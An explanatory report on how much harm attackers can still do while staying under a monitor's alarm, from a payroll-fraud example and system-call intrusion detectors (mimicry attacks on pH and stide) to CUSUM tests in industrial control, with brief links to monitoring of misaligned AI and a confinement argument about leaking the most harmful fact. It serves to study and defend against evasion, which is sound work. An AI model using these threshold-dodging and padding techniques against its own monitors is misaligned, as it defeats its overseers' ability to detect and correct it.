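# How much safety a monitor provides when attackers can evade it only by doing less harm

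## What does a monitor do to an attacker it never catches?

A monitor is a person or program that watches behaviour and raises an alarm when the behaviour looks suspicious. A store detective is a monitor, and so is the software a bank uses to check card payments for stolen cards. Computer scientists have studied monitors since about 1980 under the name of intrusion detection, meaning software that searches the events on a computer or network for signs of an attack. More recently, AI developers have put monitors on their own systems, partly to guard against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

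A monitor can reduce harm without ever raising an alarm. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to keep to behaviour that the monitor lets pass, which may be slower, smaller or clumsier than what the attacker would have done unwatched. People mostly judge monitors by what they catch, so the usual measures of a monitor's quality leave out this reduction in harm.

### Thresholds and false alarms

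Most monitors judge how suspicious behaviour is and raise an alarm when suspicion exceeds a set level, called the alarm threshold. An alarm set off by innocent behaviour is a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off an alarm. NIST's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), a bulletin from the US standards agency, treats the detection rate and the rate of false alarms as linked, so that an operator who tunes a system to catch more attacks also disturbs more innocent users, and vice versa.

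The price of a low threshold is easy to underestimate, because attacks are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces about 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. The chance that an alarm points to a real intrusion then follows from Bayes' theorem:

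P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [ P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I) ]

Here P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false alarm rate. Suppose the monitor catches every intrusion and flags only one innocent event in 100,000. Each day then brings two real alarms and one false one, so about 66% of alarms are real. If it flags one innocent event in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships led him to expect that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before that point, at around one false alarm for every real one.

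An operator therefore cannot lower the threshold all the way, so an attacker always has some room to act below it. The residual harm is the most harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm.

How much harm an attacker can do undetected depends on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows how the monitor works and adjusts to it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers the protection of Google's Gemini models against instructions hidden in the material they read. It criticises much academic work for testing defences only against attackers who do not adapt, since a resourceful attacker who knows the defence will work around it. As NIST notes, a measured detection rate depends largely on which attacks the testers chose, so a monitor that catches 99% of the attacks in a test collection may catch none by people who have studied it.

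### Caught, deterred or made smaller

A monitor that catches no careful attackers may have failed, but it may still have reduced harm in two other ways. It can deter an attack altogether, or it can lead an attacker to do less harm in order to evade it, that is, to act without raising an alarm. This report uses "dilution" to mean making harmful behaviour smaller, slower, rarer or more mixed with ordinary behaviour in order to get past a monitor.

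Criminologists have terms for the difference between deterrence and dilution. Guan and Lo (2021), in *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, trace them to Jack Gibbs, who in 1975 distinguished absolute deterrence, where fear of punishment keeps a person from ever committing a type of crime, from restrictive deterrence, where an offender continues but cuts back to lower the risk. Bruce Jacobs later divided restrictive deterrence further, separating offenders who offend less often from those who learn to hide better.

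That second split matters to anyone relying on dilution. A drug dealer who makes half as many sales for fear of the police does about half the harm, but one who learns to disguise each sale may sell as much as before. Guan and Lo also give an intermediate case, in which the dealer sells only cannabis, not heroin, because the penalty is lower. In intrusion detection, a mimicry attack works like the disguised sale, leaving a record that looks like the normal program's. Evasion therefore doesn't always reduce harm, and whether it does depends on the facts of the case.

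Dilution also requires the attacker to know about the monitor, or at least suspect it exists. A hidden camera catches thieves who would have stolen less, or nothing, if they had known about it.

### A clerk and a payment review

A hypothetical firm pays 1,000 honest invoices a month. The clerk who prepares the payments adds false invoices to pay himself. He can manage only two a month, because each needs a plausible supplier and supporting papers, and a third would make his colleagues suspicious. With nobody checking, he makes each one for $10,000, the most he can take at once without leaving the account visibly short, so the firm loses $20,000 a month.

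Now the owner has a manager review every payment above $1,000, and the manager always recognises a false invoice. The clerk knows the rule, so he cuts each false invoice to $1,000. None of them reaches the manager, and the loss falls to $2,000 a month. The review saves the firm $18,000 a month, but an owner who counted only thieves caught would give it a score of zero.

The owner could set the threshold elsewhere, at a price in honest payments held up for review. Each of those is a false alarm:

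| Manager reviews payments above | Honest payments reviewed per month | Clerk takes per month |
|---|---|---|
| (no review) | 0 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | 60 | $2,000 |
| $200 | 400 | $400 |

Lowering the review threshold from $1,000 to $200 saves another $1,600 a month but requires 340 more reviews. At 15 minutes each, those reviews take 85 hours of a manager's time, which probably costs more than the theft they prevent. A sensible owner might stop at $1,000 and accept the remaining theft.

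How much the review saves the firm depends on how long the clerk keeps stealing. At $2,000 a month, he needs ten years to take the $240,000 he could have taken in one year without the review. If he leaves after two years, the review has saved the firm a great deal. If he wants a fixed sum and is willing to wait for it, the review has only delayed the loss. It could even increase the loss. Suppose the owner would notice $20,000 a month going missing within half a year, with or without the review. A clerk who stole at that rate would take $120,000 before being stopped, while one who stole $2,000 a month would go unnoticed for ten years and take $240,000.

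Having many attackers can also cancel out the benefit of the review. Ten clerks who each keep to $2,000 a month bring the loss back to $20,000, and a hundred bring it to $200,000. The review still prevents the same percentage of theft, nine tenths of what the hundred clerks would have taken unwatched. But the firm may not survive losing $200,000 a month, even if it could have survived one reckless thief. The same arithmetic applies to any attacker who can recruit helpers, or to a program that can run in many copies.

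Finally, suppose that a locksmith will copy the key to the firm's warehouse for a single payment of $800, and that the warehouse holds $3 million of stock. The payment is under the $1,000 threshold, so the review does nothing to protect the stock. A $200 threshold would have blocked the payment and protected all of it. No threshold would reduce the loss only partly, because the clerk needs the whole key.

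### What to ask of any case

The copied key shows why it matters whether harm is all-or-nothing or graded, meaning that a smaller act does less damage. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates the graded case, calling a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". The clerk's monthly thefts fit that description, but many other harms do not, even when the monitor is watching money. The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the US inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, estimated that the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa cost $10,000 and that the 2001 attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000. The Commission found that about $300,000 of the money for the 2001 attacks passed through the hijackers' bank accounts in the United States. There is no reason to think that half the budget would have meant half the deaths.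 Secrets can work the same way. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a tight cap on how much a program can leak need not cap the damage, because a sender who reasons about consequences will use the little it can leak to reveal the single most harmful fact.

When harm comes in degrees, the total depends on how fast it builds up and how long it continues before something else stops it. Workplace fraud gives a rough sense of scale. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases. The typical fraud by one person cost the employer $55,000 over 12 months, or about $4,600 a month. Groups of three or more typically took $27,000 a month, also over 12 months, so they did far more damage without being found sooner. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1,115,000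 for those that ran for more than five years.

The same data give only weak evidence that thieves in real firms behave like the clerk. Employers whose managers carried out reviews lost a median of $84,000 per fraud, compared with $186,000 for employers without reviews, but most of that gap comes from catching people earlier. The frauds lasted 10 months with reviews and 18 without. Dividing median loss by median duration, as ACFE does for its monthly figures, gives about $8,400 a month with reviews and $10,300 without, so thieves under review were perhaps a fifth slower. For surprise audits, the same division gives about $9,300 a month with or without them, so the whole difference in losses comes from duration. That would make sense if thieves cannot adjust the size of their thefts to evade an unannounced check, but the figures are too crude to be strong evidence. Larger organisations are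 also about twice as likely as small ones to have management reviews, which makes the comparison less reliable. The data also include only frauds that somebody discovered, so they would omit a clerk who stayed under the threshold for his whole career.

If a monitor never catches an attacker, its only remaining effect is whatever the attacker gives up in order to hide. In the invented firm, the review reduced the theft only because the clerk could not manage more than two false invoices a month, a limit the review did not create. If twenty had been as easy as two, he would have gone on taking $20,000 a month in invoices of $1,000 each.

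Something close to this happened at Yale University's medical school, according to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022). A finance director there could approve purchases below $10,000 herself. From 2013 or earlier until her arrest in September 2021, she ordered computer hardware with the school's money, split the purchases into orders below that limit, and had the hardware shipped to a business that resold it. The school lost about $40.5 million, or roughly $400,000 a month. Since each order was below $10,000, she must have placed more than 4,000 of them.

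The case does not show what she would have taken with no limit in place. But the limit was a stateless test, which judges each observation alone, so it did not cap the total. A stateful test, which adds up small deviations over time, would have been adding up $400,000 a month. As far as the court record shows, to stay under the limit she only had to place extra orders and make some false statements about which medical studies needed the equipment.

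## What did it cost attackers to get past system-call monitors?

A monitor that checks several actions together should constrain an attacker more than Yale's limit on single purchases did. In the 1990s, computer scientists began building such monitors, which they call detectors, for programs on Unix and Linux computers. Starting in 2002, several groups published attacks on these detectors, and their papers show what an attacker had to give up to stay undetected.

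The detectors monitor system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to do things such as open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Unix systems of the time offered about 200 different calls. The calls a program makes, listed in order, form a fairly complete record of its interactions with the rest of the computer. An intruder who takes over a program usually has to make system calls too, and these appear in the same record.

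### Learning what is normal

In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues at the University of New Mexico proposed searching that record for intruders without describing any attack in advance. Their detector stores every short run of consecutive calls, usually six, that a program makes during ordinary use. It then checks each new run against the store and counts any that is missing as a mismatch. A cluster of mismatches suggests that somebody else's instructions are running inside the program. The group later released the method as a program called stide.

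Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, recorded a program's normal behaviour both by deliberately exercising as many of its functions as possible and by tracing it in daily use. They found that short sequences of system calls were a good guide to whether several common Unix programs were operating normally.

Suppose such a detector checks runs of three calls, and the program makes the calls A B C A B D during training. The detector then stores four runs: ABC, BCA, CAB and ABD. If a foreign call X later appears in the middle of the program's work, the three successive runs that contain it are all mismatches. But the record A B C A B C A B D produces no mismatch, although the program never made that sequence during training, because every run of three in it is already stored. Mimicry attacks rely on the detector accepting some records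 that the program itself would never produce.

The room this leaves an attacker depends on the number of familiar runs, and real programs are very repetitive. In *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, Inoue and Somayaji (2007) reused recordings from the New Mexico group, including one of a name server, a program that looks up internet addresses. In three weeks, the name server made about 6.3 million calls but only 958 different runs of six, out of the 64 trillion that two hundred different calls could form.

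### A delay that doubles

Forrest's first detector only counted mismatches. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) presented a successor that also acts on them. It runs inside Linux, watches every program on the computer, and slows down any whose recent behaviour looks odd. Somayaji and Forrest named it pH, for process homeostasis, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady through small corrections.

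To do this, pH keeps count of how many of a program's last 128 calls were abnormal. If that number, m, is at least one, pH holds up each further call by

delay = 0.01 seconds × k × 2^m

where k is a setting that the operator chooses. Somayaji and Forrest used k = 4 in their tests of attacks. At that setting, one abnormal call costs the program 0.08 seconds on every call it makes, and four cost it 0.64 seconds. Ten would cost 41 seconds per call and twenty nearly twelve hours. This makes pH a stateful test with a short memory, since 128 normal calls in a row bring the count back to zero.

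pH delays suspicious programs to limit the harm from false alarms. Commercial products of the time could already cut off a connection or kill a program, but operators rarely let them, because a mistake could lock out a legitimate user. A brief delay does little harm when the suspicion is wrong, and the delay grows only if the odd behaviour continues. The stranger the behaviour, the more pH slows the program, so it doesn't depend on a single alarm threshold. The exception is an optional rule, with a conventional threshold, that stops a suspicious program from starting any other program.

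Somayaji and Forrest tried three attacks, each of which gives an intruder full administrator's rights. One exploited a flaw in a remote-login program and caused four abnormal calls. The intruder still obtained a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, but every call the shell made took an extra 0.64 seconds, so a command that needed 100 calls would have taken over a minute. The delay never wore off because the shell's behaviour was too varied for pH to learn. Another attack used a back door in the same login program, and the delays slowed the intruder's connection but did not prevent the login. The optional rule stopped both of these attacks.

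It did nothing against the third attack, which worked through a mail program. But a single process in that attack produced 47 abnormal calls, and delays of at least two hours effectively stopped it. The authors conceded that a patient intruder might wait out even that delay, and suggested killing any program that pH had delayed for about half an hour.

The monitor also slowed honest users' work. Monitoring alone slowed a large compilation job by about 4%. With delays switched on, an unusual action by the user could slow the program that controls the screen and freeze the whole session, which happened on the researchers' own computers.

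### One exploit against one detector

The three attackers in those tests did not try to avoid detection. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined how pH would perform against an adaptive attacker. They chose pH mainly because it was the only detector whose full source code they could get. Shortly before, Somayaji had suggested that evading pH might be possible in principle but would be difficult in practice.

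Wagner and Soto put the question in terms of two sets of records. Let A be all the records of system calls that the detector accepts without an alarm, and let M be all the records that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when at least one record belongs to both sets:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

For a detector that looks only at short runs of system calls, a computer can check in under a second whether any sequence of calls would achieve a given goal without being detected. If none would, the attacker cannot achieve that goal undetected, but may have other goals, each of which needs its own check.

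Wagner and Soto trained pH on wu-ftpd, a program that serves files over the internet, by running hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then picked a published attack on wu-ftpd, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected it. After taking control of the server, this attack makes 15 system calls and ends with an administrator's shell. Wagner and Soto searched for a version that pH would not detect and found that none existed. Three of the calls never appeared in the server's normal behaviour, so any sequence of calls that included one of them would produce mismatches.

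The detector had done well up to this point, but Wagner and Soto then asked whether the attacker needed those three calls. One was not really necessary. The other two served only to open the shell, so Wagner and Soto gave up the shell and chose another harmful goal, adding a hidden administrator account to the server's password file. This time the two sets overlapped. Their program produced a disguised record with no mismatches, so pH would raise no alarm and impose no delay at any setting.

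The disguised record is about 135 calls long. Only 8 of those calls, or roughly one in seventeen, do the attacker's work, and the rest are there to make the record look normal. The extra calls might add only a few thousandths of a second, since a simple call took about 6 microseconds with pH running on the 266 MHz computer that Somayaji and Forrest used.

Wagner and Soto acknowledged that they never turned the disguised record into a working exploit or ran one against a machine that pH was protecting. They checked the record with stide, which is stricter than pH, and stide found nothing unfamiliar in it. Their test covered one exploit, one server program, one configuration of one operating system, and one detector. They thought this showed that a risk existed, but not how large it was.

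Wagner and Soto also did not measure how much effort or knowledge such an attack takes. Their own search needed only a few hours once the software was ready, but they are experts and had access to the detector's exact record of normal runs. An outsider would have to infer that record from similar machines, and they did not test how well this works. They also did not test a newer version of pH that looked at nine calls at a time.

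The test probably made the attack harder than it would have been in practice, because the server did nothing but send large files during training. On a busy server with more varied work, pH would have learned more runs of system calls as normal, giving an attacker more of them to use.

The effort also matters less if only one person has to make it. The attack script that Wagner and Soto started from already included a way out of a common confinement measure and used it every time, as did many other scripts of the day. Wagner and Soto expected that someone would likewise work out how to evade a popular detector, and everyone else would copy the method. *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) reported that two research groups had automated mimicry attacks on stide.

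### A diluted record and diluted harm

The attacker in this test lost the interactive shell, and so could no longer look around the computer and improvise. That handicaps an intruder who does not know in advance what the machine holds. But the hidden administrator account gave the attacker a way back in. Wagner and Soto judged the new attack about as harmful as the old one, which seems right, although nobody measured the harm. Later use of the account might also have drawn attention.

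The detector therefore changed the record of the attack a great deal but did little to reduce the harm. In the invented firm, the clerk had to steal less because the manager's rule measured the thing he was taking. pH instead measured the order of system calls, which has little to do with how much damage they do. Like most detectors of the time, it ignored a call's arguments, such as which file to open, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. Adding harmless calls around a harmful one does not make it less harmful, whereas a smaller disturbance to a physical process may well do less damage.

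Slowing the attacker down helps little when the damage takes only a few steps. A delay of 0.64 seconds per call would make searching through a company's files very slow, but it would add only about five seconds to a task of eight calls.

Other attackers would have had to give up much more. Wagner and Soto considered an intruder who makes no extra system calls and only corrupts what the program computes. Their examples are a web browser that hides every headline about one political party, and a mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third message from the chief executive. No system-call monitor can detect this. Wagner and Soto were reassured that the harm such an intruder can do to the rest of the system "appears to be limited". Apart from exceptionally rare flaws in the operating system, the intruder has no way to install software or read files that the program was not already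 reading.

Hiding reduces the harm such an intruder does to the computer, probably by a lot, but it may protect the people who rely on the computer less well. Changing a sentence in a chief executive's email to say the opposite could harm a company more than a hidden account on its file server would.

Patience alone does not get an attacker far either. An intruder could leave the attack unchanged and wait until the detector would accept it as normal. In the wu-ftpd test, waiting would never have worked, because three of the attack's calls did not occur in normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto thought a patient attacker somewhat more dangerous than a careless one, but one who "still has to get lucky to cause any harm". pH would have held off anyone who insisted on the original attack, but it failed against an attacker willing to accept a slightly different outcome.

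### Did later detectors leave attackers with less?

Over the next few years, researchers tried several ways to close the gap. Their results describe software written before 2010, not the monitors that companies run today.

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, reached conclusions similar to Wagner and Soto's at about the same time, by a different method and with attacks they actually carried out. They exploited a blind spot in stide. A detector that compares six calls at a time cannot detect an anomaly that shows only over seven or more.

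The natural remedy is to compare longer runs, but this raises the number of false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji's 2007 comparison gives daily figures for the name server:

| Calls per run | False alarms per day, stide's method | False alarms per day, pH's method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 1,534 | 7.1 |

With runs of 32, stide's method produces more than one false alarm a minute from a single name server, or over 1,400 a day. These would far outnumber alarms from real intrusions, well past the point at which Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting an alarm.

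The method in pH does much better because it accepts more runs. Instead of storing whole runs, it stores which calls have come one place before each call, two places before, and so on, and it accepts any combination of these. On the name server, stide accepts the 958 runs of six calls that it has learned, while pH's method accepts about 9.4 million. This makes pH less likely to flag innocent users, but it also gives a mimic far more runs to choose from.

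Inoue and Somayaji suggested softening the trade-off by checking only some positions in a long run of system calls and keeping those positions secret. When they checked 10 randomly chosen positions out of 32, false alarms under stide's method fell from 1,534 a day to about 16. An attacker who does not know the positions has to make all 32 look right or guess, and Inoue and Somayaji thought guessing might take thousands of attempts and alert the administrators. They did not test the idea against a mimicry attack.

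Monitors can also restrict attackers by using more information about each call. *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2004) compared detectors that record where in the program a call comes from and which chain of routines led to it. The paper used an automated search on four server programs to find the shortest undetected attack that achieved Wagner and Soto's second goal, the hidden administrator account. In one version of the Apache web server, a detector that tracked the whole chain but stored only one previous call could still miss an attack of 28 calls. When it stored two or more, no undetected version of the attack existed. Tracking the chain added less than 6% to the running time of a test job.

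The number of calls is a poor measure of what the attacker loses. An attack of 28 calls creates the same account as an attack of six, and Gao and colleagues noted that intruders can often make as many calls as they like. The size of the attack code may be a tighter limit. Intruders can fake the additional information that these detectors check, but this makes the code larger, by several kilobytes on one server, and the flaw they exploit may leave room for much less.

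The finding that the attack became impossible is stronger, because it means the attacker cannot create the account unnoticed. But it covers only one goal. Wagner and Soto's first search also found no undetected attack, and they succeeded after changing the goal. Gao and colleagues found that a detector with a longer memory more often leaves only one permitted next step, which suggests that other attacks would also become harder to hide. They assumed that the detectors had seen all normal behaviour during training, so their results leave out the false alarms that greater precision would bring.

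Neither of these approaches takes into account what a call does. *Anomalous System Call Detection* (2006), by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, describes a detector that examines the arguments of calls and ignores their order. It learns, for instance, the typical length of the file names a program uses, the mix of characters in them, and which user accounts the program normally switches to.

The new detector was tested on recordings that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had made in 1999 to compare detectors. The recordings contained 25 attacks that exploited a particular kind of programming error. The new detector found all 25 and raised 39 false alarms, while Forrest's method missed 3 and raised 208. The Lincoln attackers were not trying to get past either detector, so these results provide little evidence of how well either would detect attackers who adapt to it.

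According to Inoue and Somayaji, a 2003 detector that checked system-call arguments caught Wagner and Soto's disguised attack. The calls used as padding had no real work to do, and their arguments looked strange. But Wagner and Soto had designed their attack for a detector that ignored arguments, and an attacker who knew about the new one would have designed it differently. Mutz and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2003 detector, said that their own similar detector would miss an attack whose arguments look just like normal ones.

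Checking the arguments of system calls still seems more likely to reduce harm than checking their order, because the arguments determine which files and accounts a call affects. An attacker who has to keep them ordinary is more or less confined to things the program ordinarily does. In 2008 Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson showed that an attack on the Apache web server could get past detectors of this kind. The attack could not obtain an administrator's shell, but it could steal financial information or impersonate a website. Losing control of the machine was a substantial loss for the attacker, but for the owner of an online shop, the theft of customers' financial details may be most of the harm they had to worry about.

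All these results concern what an intruder does after taking control of a program. Wagner and Soto assumed that the break-in itself leaves no trace in the record, which they considered true of many common attacks but not all. In later tests on four Unix programs, the break-ins were often conspicuous. During a break-in, the program is still running its own code and reacting to malformed input, so the intruder has little control over which system calls the program makes.

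In a newer release of wu-ftpd, one of the four programs, the break-in accounted for 86% of the calls in the original attack and 73% of the mismatches that stide recorded. Even if everything after the break-in had looked normal, stide would have found mismatches in 3% to 25% of the runs it checked, depending on the program. The mismatches came in clusters, so pH's doubling delay would have grown to days and frozen the attacks. The harmful part comes after the break-in, so an intruder whom pH stops there does no harm. However, these detectors were trained on only five to ten scripted sessions per program, so they would probably have flagged a good deal of innocent behaviour too.

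Inoue and Somayaji argued in 2006 that mimicry had distracted researchers from more serious problems. Somayaji had a stake in the question because he had built the monitor pH, but their main evidence is a count of the attacks in Forrest's 1996 paper. Only one could reasonably have been disguised, because only that one ran the intruder's own code inside the program. Most of the others misused features the program already had. One got a mail program to save an undeliverable message over a file the attacker chose. In such cases the attacker supplies no code and has little control over the system calls that the monitor records.

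Some of the detectors that best resisted mimicry could not catch that kind of attack. They derived the rules for a program's behavior from its code, so they raised no false alarms, but they also accepted anything the code allowed, including the mail program's mistake. Inoue and Somayaji thought that false alarms and the need for training, more than mimicry, had kept detectors like Forrest's out of general use. They pointed out that people install firewalls and virus scanners, even though determined attackers get past those too, because they stop common threats without much trouble.

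## How can harm be measured when no attack is detected?

The harm that Wagner and Soto's hidden administrator account could do has no obvious unit. But engineers who protect industrial control systems, the computers that run waterworks, power grids and factories, can measure harm in centimetres of water above a tank's safe level, or in how far a grid's frequency is from its proper value.

An industrial controller reads its sensors, compares the readings with a target, and sends commands to pumps and valves. An attacker who falsifies the readings or the commands can push the process slightly or far off target. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) set out to measure how far an attacker can push the process without raising an alarm.

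### Why detection rates don't help

Researchers usually evaluate a monitor with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. Every point on the curve uses the same set of attacks. But an adaptive attacker would respond to a lower threshold by switching to a less harmful attack that stays below it. The detection rate would then be zero at every threshold, so good and bad monitors would have the same flat curve.

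In a first trial by Urbina and colleagues, a monitor did very well by the usual standard, its detection rate. They attacked the stage of a room-sized research water-treatment plant that controls acidity by adding hydrochloric acid. In one attack they falsified the acidity sensor so that the acid pump kept running. In another they made the pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped. One of their two detection tests caught both attacks and several random ones they tried afterwards, a detection rate of 100%. They were not very reassured by this, and *Intrusion Detection for ICS*, a poster on the work, describes the problem as "We Can Always Create Attacks That Are Detected".

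*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) found the same gap in a detector for a hydraulic system. The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single sensor channel, with false alarms on about 3% of normal data. The paper also examined combinations of a task and up to four sensors. For 65% of them, some small coordinated change to the sensors left the detector's score unchanged, to a first approximation.

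Testing a monitor on recorded data can overstate its detection rate, even for a simple, fixed attack. In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, Tadj (2026) simulated a plant for perishable goods with three sensors: an inventory count, an energy meter and a spoilage index. A simple monitor checked whether each reading lay within its normal range. When Tadj falsified the recorded energy readings after the run, so that the controller never reacted to them, the monitor detected the attack in 92% of runs. When the controller did react, as it would in a working plant, the detection rate was 14%. The controller steered the false reading back towards its target, so the reading looked normal while the true energy level moved away from the target.

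### Two ways to test a deviation

The monitors that Urbina and colleagues compared all contain a model of the physical process, which predicts the next sensor reading. If an intake valve opens, for instance, the water in the tank should rise at a known rate. Write y_k for the reading at time k and ŷ_k for the prediction. The difference between them is the residual, a term from statistics that has nothing to do with residual harm:

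r_k = |y_k − ŷ_k|

A stateless test looks at each residual by itself and raises an alarm when

r_k > τ

where τ is the alarm threshold. The most common stateful test in this field is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total S:

S_0 = 0

S_{k+1} = max(0, S_k + r_k − δ)

The test raises an alarm when the total S exceeds τ, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ is the amount of deviation the test ignores at each step. Real sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so even a process that isn't under attack constantly produces small residuals. Without an allowance, these would eventually push S over any threshold.

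The noise therefore limits how strict the test can be. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) studied a version of CUSUM that adds up squared residuals. They proved that when there is no attack, the total stays bounded as long as the allowance is larger than the average amount added at each step. An allowance just above that average makes the test most sensitive, but then a small error in the operator's estimate of the noise is enough to cause frequent false alarms.

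A small example shows how much difference the running total makes. Suppose a monitor watches a tank with no water flowing in or out, and predicts that each reading will equal the last. Both tests have a threshold of 1 cm, and the CUSUM test has an allowance of 0.1 cm. An attacker replaces the true readings with false ones that gradually rise, so each later prediction equals the previous false reading.

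Under the stateless test, each reading can differ from the one before by 1 cm, so 100 readings can carry the false level 100 cm away from the true one. Under CUSUM, the first reading can jump by 1.1 cm, which is the threshold plus one allowance. The running total then stands at the threshold, and each of the other 99 readings can add only 0.1 cm. The drift after 100 readings is 1.1 + 9.9 = 11 cm. In general, n readings permit a drift of n × τ under the stateless test and τ + n × δ under CUSUM:

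| Readings | Drift under the stateless test | Drift under CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 10 | 10 cm | 2 cm |
| 100 | 100 cm | 11 cm |
| 1,000 | 1,000 cm | 101 cm |

CUSUM allows a slightly larger single jump than the stateless test but restricts persistent deviations much more tightly. An attacker can still cause about as much drift in 1,000 readings under CUSUM as in 100 under the stateless test.

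The stateless test has the same weakness as Yale's limit on single purchases, and so did earlier monitors for self-driving vehicles. *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants* reports that an attack could get past those monitors by introducing a small deviation over time, and that a monitor with a CUSUM test detected it.

### Harm against false alarms

Urbina and colleagues proposed to grade a monitor by two quantities. One is the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, in whatever variable matters for safety. The other is the expected time between false alarms. To estimate the second, they run the process without any attack for a time T and count the false alarms, n:

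expected time between false alarms ≈ T / n

Each threshold gives one point on a curve, with harm on the vertical axis and the time between false alarms on the horizontal axis. Lowering the threshold reduces the harm but makes false alarms more frequent. A monitor with a lower curve is better, because undetected attackers can do less harm for the same rate of false alarms.

They preferred the time between false alarms to the false alarm rate because a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the monitor makes a decision. A rate of one in 1,000 means a false alarm every 17 minutes if the monitor checks a reading each second, but only one every six weeks if it checks a reading each hour. The rate is even harder to interpret for a stateful test, which may wait for more readings before it decides. An operator can also tell immediately whether one false alarm an hour is tolerable, which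 avoids the problem Axelsson described, where false alarms far outnumber real ones even though the rate sounds tiny.

The tank example was unfair by this standard because it gave both tests the same threshold. Real readings are noisy, and CUSUM adds up the noise, so at a threshold of 1 cm it would usually raise more false alarms than the stateless test. In a fair comparison, both tests would have the same time between false alarms. Suppose that required raising the CUSUM threshold to 5 cm. The drift over 100 readings would grow only from 11 cm to 15 cm, because the attacker can exploit the threshold only once. Raising the stateless threshold to 5 cm would increase the drift from 100 cm to 500 cm. CUSUM therefore allows much less drift when an operator wants few false alarms.

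The ten-to-one ratio in the example came from the numbers chosen, and CUSUM's advantage can be much smaller. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, simulated a chemical reactor with three sensors and tuned each test to raise false alarms on 5% of readings. An attacker who raises no alarm can then push the reactor about 1.6 times as far under the single-reading test as under CUSUM. A test that adds up the last 50 readings comes within about a tenth of CUSUM's result. The single-reading test does better than CUSUM only when false alarms occur on roughly 40% of readings or more, a rate no operator would accept. The gap widens as false alarms become rarer, because the single-reading test then needs a higher threshold but CUSUM doesn't need a larger allowance.

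Such comparisons do not always require a model of the particular plant. *Anomaly Detector Metrics for Sensor Data Attacks in Control Systems* considers an attacker who controls every sensor of a linear system, where effects are proportional to their causes. The greatest harm the attacker can do undetected scales with a single number, which depends only on how many sensors the system has, which test the operator uses and how that test is tuned.

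The curve can also show where lowering the threshold adds few false alarms. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) reports simulations of 1,000 randomly generated systems, starting from the lowest threshold at which noise could never cause a false alarm. The limit on the attacker's effect fell linearly as the threshold was lowered. In many of the systems, a threshold of three quarters of the starting value produced hardly any false alarms, presumably because noise rarely reaches its worst possible value. In those systems, an operator who insisted on no false alarms would allow the attacker a larger effect in order to prevent very few of them.

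### Acidity, a water tank and a power grid

It is difficult to measure both false alarms and the harm from undetected attacks well in the same place. Recordings from a working plant give realistic false alarms, but researchers can't attack the plant to measure the harm. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms are artificial. A research plant falls in between, since its equipment is real but researchers must not wreck it. Urbina and colleagues used all three.

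They first returned to the acidity of the water, which is hard to predict because it responds to the acid pump nonlinearly and only after a delay. They compared three models of the process, one linear and two nonlinear, each with a CUSUM test, and ran ten undetected attacks that averaged four minutes. The attacker aimed to make the water about a hundred times as acidic as its target level, the point at which it damages the filter membranes and pipes. This would take the attacker more than five minutes under the most detailed nonlinear model and less than three under the other two.

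With the same test, a better model slowed the attacker by at least 40%. The linear model was the same kind that had helped detect every attack in the first trial, so the perfect detection rate there had hidden a real weakness. However, the curves for this experiment cover only settings with a few minutes or less between false alarms, which no operator would tolerate for long. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the number of minutes.

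The researchers next attacked a tank in the same plant. The controller shuts the inlet when the sensor reports a level of 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause a spill, the attacker has to make the reported level more than 0.3 metres lower than the true level by the time the inlet shuts. A tank is easy to model, since the change in level is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base. The remaining difference was the choice of test. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes and measured false alarms over eight hours without attacks.

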